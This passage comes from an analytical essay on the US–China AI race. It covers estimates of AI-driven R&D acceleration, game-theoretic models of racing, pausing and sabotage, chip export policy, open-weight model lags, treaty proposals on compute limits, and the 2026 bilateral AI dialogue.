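A first improvement of 1 per cent therefore leads to a second of about 0.6 per cent and a third of about 0.3 per cent, and the effect dies away. The loop would sustain itself only if each point on the index added at least 15 per cent to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI was not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the return was rising.

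They called this calculation very rough. The estimates of algorithmic progress they cite range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure is right and nothing else changes, the requirement drops to about 7 per cent and the loop already sustains itself. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding models rose 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year, the requirement would rise to about 23 per cent.

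Seven weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and employs Cunningham, had examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and its tentative view that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

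A doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself, because a loop well short of that threshold could eventually double the pace. If each 1 per cent improvement led to a further 0.5 per cent, that to 0.25 per cent, and so on, the total would approach 2 per cent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number", borrowed from the study of epidemics, which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. Progress can be fast while the number is below the threshold of 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

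People still limit the process. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, and the company as a whole was only about twice as fast. But METR also concluded, with little confidence, that no major bottleneck would stop progress over the next twelve months.

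A rival's position depends on whether it accelerates too. Suppose the leading laboratory is ahead by half a year of progress at the old pace, and then doubles its speed. If the rival does not speed up, the gap grows to one and a half years of progress after twelve months. If the rival also doubles its speed, the gap stays the same size, but the rival can cover it in three months instead of six. Anthropic's own acceleration is therefore consistent with a lead that widens or one that shrinks in calendar time.

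Progress may also speed up only in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skill of improving algorithms from the broader abilities that affect the economy, and show that the first could accelerate without the second. A country could then gain a compounding lead in AI research but little extra power from it.

The assessment ran into a problem of relative gains. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the evidence was commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap to go faster. He accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. Governments that want to verify each other's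 progress would face the same difficulty, with more at stake.

### A race in which caution costs time

If the first to finish wins everything, competitors may neglect safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this temptation. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses how much effort to put into safety, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. A team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety effort is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

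Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety effort s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s times e. Against this, the team makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance when

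s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. With µ = 1, the probability of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the danger. More teams also raise it at these values, whereas in Snidal's argument more states made cooperation easier. Information about the teams' capabilities raises the danger too, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. The inspectors whom institutionalists recommend could therefore make a race more dangerous if there is no agreement to enforce. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy can make it harder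 to build the trust that an agreement needs.

Enmity looks like r, since both measure how much a state minds a rival's success, but it combines two things. Suppose a successful AI brings its owner 1 and the losing side w. A team that subtracts r times the other's payoff values its own success at 1 − rw and the rival's at w − r. Rescaling these so that its own success counts as 1 gives

e = (1 + r)(1 − w)/(1 − rw).

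If the loser gets half as much as the winner (w = 0.5), two teams that know nobody's capability face these risks:

| r | Enmity | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

At r = 0, enmity is 1 − w, the part of the prize that a team misses by losing. A team that does not dislike its rival still has an enmity of 0.9 if it expects the loser to get only a tenth as much as the winner, and the probability of disaster is then 44 per cent. Believing in a decisive advantage means believing that w is close to 0, so this belief can produce a dangerous race even between two states that care only about absolute gains.

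When r is larger than w, enmity is above 1 and a team would rather see a disaster than its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues excluded such cases, and assumed that all teams feel the same enmity and that cutting safety always saves time. The percentages come entirely from these assumptions, so they show which conditions make a race worse, but the real probability of a disaster could be very different.

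One of their results supports the case for seeking a large lead. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety effort equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.25 allows only a quarter of full safety, while a lead of 1 allows full safety. A government might therefore want to be far ahead so that it can be careful. But the team behind would want the same lead, and they cannot both have it.

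### The belief in American and Chinese policy

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

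Under the old rule, the United States aimed to keep a fixed lead, so if China advanced by one generation, the United States could sell it chips one generation better. Under the new rule no lead is large enough, so any sale that helps China catch up counts as a loss. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

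This policy bears on whether states fear only falling behind, as the word "defensive" in Grieco's theory implies. The United States already led in advanced chips and gave up sales to widen its lead, which fits his formula better than it fits that word. Fear that a rival will use force explains the policy equally well, though. Sullivan said that advances in computing were driving military modernisation, and a government that expects a rival's small lead to become dangerous may want a wide margin without valuing superiority for its own sake.

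Washington soon departed from the rule. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, made slower versions for China, and the government tightened the limits in 2023 to cover them. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that summer. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Rules issued in January 2026 capped sales of such chips to China at half the number sold to American customers, a kind of parity rule.

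A government that believed chips were the path to a decisive lead would be unlikely to sell them for a share of the revenue unless it thought the buyer had another supplier. Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, their domestic supplier. Suppose a sale is worth 1 unit to the United States and 3 to China. Washington would then refuse if r were above a third. But if China could get 2 of those 3 units from Huawei anyway, the sale would add only 1 unit to China's position, and Washington should sell at any r below 1. Opponents replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to fill the gap. The two sides could therefore agree on r and still disagree about the sale.

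Beijing also had doubts about buying, and in 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 chip. That would be strange if Beijing cared only about having more chips that year, but reasonable if it expected Washington to exploit its dependence on American chips later.

American statements often describe AI as a contest with a winner. An executive order of January 2025 committed the government to enhancing America's "global AI dominance", and its AI plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*. In the same month China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting AI become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. These statements are weak evidence of what either side would accept, because a leader has reason to talk about winning and a follower about sharing, whatever their values of r. Xi Jinping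 had also called for Chinese self-reliance in AI a few months earlier.

It is also unclear whether either government believes in a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. The American plan defined the stakes as setting global standards and gaining economic and military benefits, which many countries have done without dominating the world. Sullivan later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the policy was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to avoid conflict. He thought this approach could withstand even very powerful AI.

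Some AI company heads have been more willing to argue for slowing down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Huang disagreed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who led.

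### Stopping a rival before it wins

If retaliating after a rival has won would be too late, a state may try to act earlier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any state's bid for sole control of superintelligent AI would threaten the others, whether it succeeded or ended in a loss of control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks on its computers, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

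Sabotage lowers q, the chance that a cheater gains a decisive lead before anyone responds. If q is 0.5, an agreement fails at any discount factor below 1. If sabotage would stop 60 per cent of attempts, q drops to 0.2 and the agreement needs a discount factor of only 0.63. Sabotage could thus make timely retaliation possible and give the leading state a reason to accept limits it would otherwise refuse.

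This works only if a government can tell when a rival is getting close. METR had eleven weeks, Anthropic's consent and interviews with about 15 employees, and its estimate of the speed-up still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less access. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Bombing a data centre also leaves the rival with its researchers and any copies of its models stored elsewhere.

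A government that cannot be sure whether a rival will gain a decisive lead has to act on an estimate. Suppose A would lose all 10 of its units if B gained such a lead. Sabotage would be certain to work, but A would lose 3 units, including any losses from B's likely response. A does better to attack once it thinks B has more than a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. B may therefore be attacked even if it is building data centres for ordinary commercial reasons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states reduce this risk by agreeing which projects are threatening and by allowing inspections. Without such an understanding, B has good reason to hide its data centres or put them underground, and A would probably take that as further evidence that B is trying to win.

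## Why shared danger and fast diffusion may weaken the concern

A government that expects a small AI lead to become permanent has reason to refuse almost any deal that helps its rival. It has less reason to refuse if rivals copy each advance before the leader can do much with it, or if a serious accident would hurt the leader as badly as everyone else.

Copying makes the opening deal easier for A to accept. Without copying, A gains 2 units and B gains 4, so A refuses if r, the weight it puts on B's payoff, is above 0.5. If A later copies half of B's lead, A gains 3 units and B still gains 4, so A refuses only if r is above 0.75.

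### How long a lead lasts

Outsiders can rarely test unreleased models, so they compare released ones. Most comparisons are between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the lag between them is a rough guide to how far China trails the United States in AI.

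Epoch AI, a research institute, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so points convert only loosely into months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as an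 American model almost seven months older, at roughly half the cost.

Other tests found longer lags. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills. AISI had warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two American models made in April. When AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder.

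On these figures, China is four to eight months behind, down from as much as five years, as DW reports. The true gap could be larger, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Some of the catching up may also depend on the leader. The Decoder raises the possibility that Kimi K3 trails because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that relies on distillation might fall further behind if the leader restricted access to its models.

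### Turning a lead into power

A six-month lead in AI matters less if the leader needs years to put the technology to use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries pull ahead more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial economy by using machine-based manufacturing in many industries. In the 1980s Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, yet it never overtook the United States, where businesses used computers more widely. Ding attributed much of this success to education systems that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

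Adopting a new technology can take decades. American power companies began selling electricity in the 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. Suppose two rival economies each need five years to absorb a new AI capability at a steady rate, and one obtains it six months after the other. When the leader finishes, the rival will have absorbed 90 per cent of it.

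This reasoning applies better to industrial output than to weapons, which a single agency can use without wider adoption. People who expect a decisive advantage also think that a capable enough AI would do much of the work that now slows adoption, such as rewriting software and redesigning factories. If Ding is right, the concern may only shift. Washington would have less reason to worry about who has the best model, and more reason to worry about the cheap, "good enough" Chinese models that DW describes, if businesses in China put them to use faster than American businesses use better ones.

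### A loss that both sides share

Suppose A and B would each lose L units in a disaster. A state that subtracts r times its rival's payoff from its own values the disaster at −L + rL, or −(1 − r)L, because the rival's loss partly makes up for its own. At r = 0.5 the state counts only half of its loss, and at r = 1 it counts none of it. The kind of state Powell described cares about its own survival and gives no weight to its rival's payoff, so it counts its loss in full.

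The difference affects whether a state would keep to a joint pause in AI development. Suppose the pause is worth 40 to each side. If one side races while the other pauses, the racer gets 100 and the other gets 0, but there is a probability q of a disaster that leaves both at −100. The pause is worth 40(1 − r) to a state with weight r, and racing alone is worth

100(1 − q) − 100q(1 − r), which simplifies to 100 − q(200 − 100r).

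The state therefore keeps to the pause only if

q ≥ (60 + 40r)/(200 − 100r).

The table gives this threshold, and the threshold for a worse disaster that leaves both sides at −1,000:

| r | Lowest q at which the state pauses, if disaster means −100 | The same, if disaster means −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 48% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If the danger is just large enough to persuade a state indifferent to relative gains to pause, a rivalrous state would still race. But a worse disaster greatly lowers the threshold for pausing unless r is close to 1, and the survey evidence suggested that most people's r is well below that.

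A state discounts shared losses only if it values being ahead. Under the purely defensive version of Grieco's formula, a state minds only being behind, and it is level with its rival both in a pause and after a disaster. Its threshold is therefore 30 per cent, however much it dislikes falling behind. If the coefficient is 1 for falling behind and 0.2 for moving ahead, the threshold rises to 36 per cent.

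A state also has to consider what happens if its rival races. Suppose that if both race, each has an even chance of winning the 100, and the risk of disaster is still q. With r at 0 and q at 40 per cent, the expected payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 40, 40 | −40, 20 |
| A races | 20, −40 | −10, −10 |

This is a stag hunt, and A should pause if it is more than 60 per cent sure that B will. If q is 20 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If q is below about 7 per cent, it is a deadlock, because each side expects to do better in an open race than if both pause.

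The figures treat losing the race as worth 0. Powell's state might expect the winner to destroy it, so suppose the loser also ends up at −100. The 30 per cent threshold stands, because racing alone is no more attractive than before. But at a q of 40 per cent, A now has to be 75 per cent sure that B will pause before it pauses itself. Fear of the rival therefore makes trust more important, but the pause itself is worth as much as before.

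### Whether a race defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) argued for restraint in *The Manhattan Trap*. They began with two assumptions that could lead the United States to race: that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both are true, they wrote, a race could provoke a war between great powers, lead to AI that nobody controls, and undermine liberal democracy. They concluded that governments face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and could probably agree to control the technology.

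The argument can hold even if no single danger is enormous. If a government puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent and the chance of war at 25 per cent, its chance of suffering at least one is about 33 per cent, if the two are independent. That is just enough for a state with an r of 0 to prefer the pause, provided war would be as bad as losing control. If damage to its own political system would also cut the value of winning from 100 to 80, the threshold falls from 30 to 22 per cent.

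This would no longer hold if r were 0.5, since the threshold would then be 53 per cent. The race would also remain a prisoner's dilemma for an official who believes that superintelligence would be decisive, that American engineers will control it and that Beijing will not dare to attack. The third danger would presumably carry less weight in Beijing, since China is not a liberal democracy.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modelled states that trade safety against speed, with any disaster falling on all of them. Races were usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improved the chance of victory. This gives some reason to expect that, if copying and slow adoption make small leads less valuable, competitors will be more careful as well as less worried about relative gains. Learning about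 a rival's capability could make races in the model safer or more dangerous, because a state might discover that it was far enough ahead or behind to stop taking risks, or that the race was close and it should cut corners.

Trager and Eoghan Stafford asked in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) whether a leader could prevent a dangerous race by sharing knowledge, much as nuclear powers offered civilian technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. In the example above, if A gives B 10 units of benefits during the pause, A gets 30 and B gets 50. With r at 0, B now keeps to the pause if q is at least 25 per cent, and A does if q is at least 35 per cent. If A thinks the risk is 40 per cent and B thinks it is 27 per cent, both will keep to this pause, though B would have broken the equal one. A government can thus get a less worried rival to be careful by giving it more of the benefits, provided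 the government doesn't mind the rival's larger share too much.

However, fast copying makes a pause harder to maintain. If the United States and China stopped for a year, a company eight months behind them and outside the agreement could catch up and then lead for four months. AISI also notes that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards. Diffusion therefore makes one rival's lead less frightening but increases the number of parties who could cause the disaster.

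### What a matched limit would have to measure

The most detailed proposal for a joint halt comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require monitoring of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

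Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 21 times that much computing power to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used almost six times that much to train Kimi K2.5. Both countries would have to stop training new models at their current scale. But a common limit on each run would not make the two sides equal. If A had five times as many chips as B, it could do five times as many permitted runs. Limiting both sides to B's number of chips would force A to give up four fifths of its own, while a freeze would preserve its five-to-one advantage. Negotiators would face the same choice as those who divided up battleships in 1921.

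Equal computing power would not guarantee equal capability either. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150, although Moonshot apparently used less than a tenth as much computing power. Moonshot had almost six more months to learn how to train such a model, and Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computing power speculative. Still, a parity rule based on chips would favour whichever side had the better algorithms.

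Better algorithms would also make the limit on computing power less effective over time. If efficiency triples every year, in two years a training run at the limit will achieve what would take nine times as much computing power today. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the run will achieve what now takes 10²⁶ calculations, more than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-5. The MIRI team therefore also wanted to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments may trust this provision least, because inspectors can count chips in a building far more easily than they can detect a new idea. The team acknowledged that the political will for such a treaty did not yet exist.

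Negotiators would also have to decide whose computing power counts. Chinese organisations rent chips in data centres abroad, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the U.S. Commerce Department has introduced restrictions on this. A limit on China based on territory would miss the rented chips, while one based on ownership would count them towards another country's total.

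The slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026 was looser. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic accepted the evaluators without waiting for others, which it could do because the step does little to weaken its position. Amodei has since also called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had hurt OpenAI competitively.

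A speed limit, like a fixed ratio of warships, would keep the country that is behind from catching up. This gives China a reason to object even if it accepts that the danger is real. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, answered that "development is paramount". He preferred restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to powerful people with vested interests setting the pace. Neither objection proves that China is concerned about relative gains, since a country that only wanted the benefits of AI might also refuse to slow down.

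### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

The American and Chinese governments have so far looked for measures that do not limit their AI race. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). American officials then announced plans for a line to report AI incidents, but Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

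The American negotiator, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, has spoken of both shared dangers and winning. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, quotes his warning a few weeks earlier that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. On 10 November he said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Common tests might bring governments' estimates of the risk closer together, which could affect whether they race. In the pause example with r at 0, a government that puts the risk at 40 per cent and one that puts it at 10 per cent disagree about whether to race, even though they want the same things.

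A state may hesitate to use an incident line even though the line does not determine which state ranks higher. Suppose an alert cuts the chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm to each side by one percentage point, which is worth 1 to each. Suppose it also reveals something about the sender's model that is worth 0.5 to the rival. Sending the alert is then worth 1 − 1.5r to the sender, where r is the weight it puts on the rival's gain, so it keeps quiet if r is above two thirds. Governments are more likely to send alerts that reveal less about how their models work.

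The details remain vague. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two governments did not put this in a written statement. Neither has explained how it would check compliance. Each has a strong interest in keeping commanders in control of weapons, so the understanding may not require either to give up much.

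TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that Trump also said after the meeting that he and Xi would create joint safety mechanisms. At the same press conference he said he would bar American companies from building data centres abroad, and suggested that exports of advanced chips had helped other countries catch up. He has called AI "almost completely good" and opposes what he calls globalist regulation. If he means this, his estimate of q is low, and shared danger gives him little reason to accept a limit.

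The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. In December, however, Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident line as unclear. Gong, the Chinese strategist who objected to a slowdown, still wanted the line to work, and said the two sides first had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.
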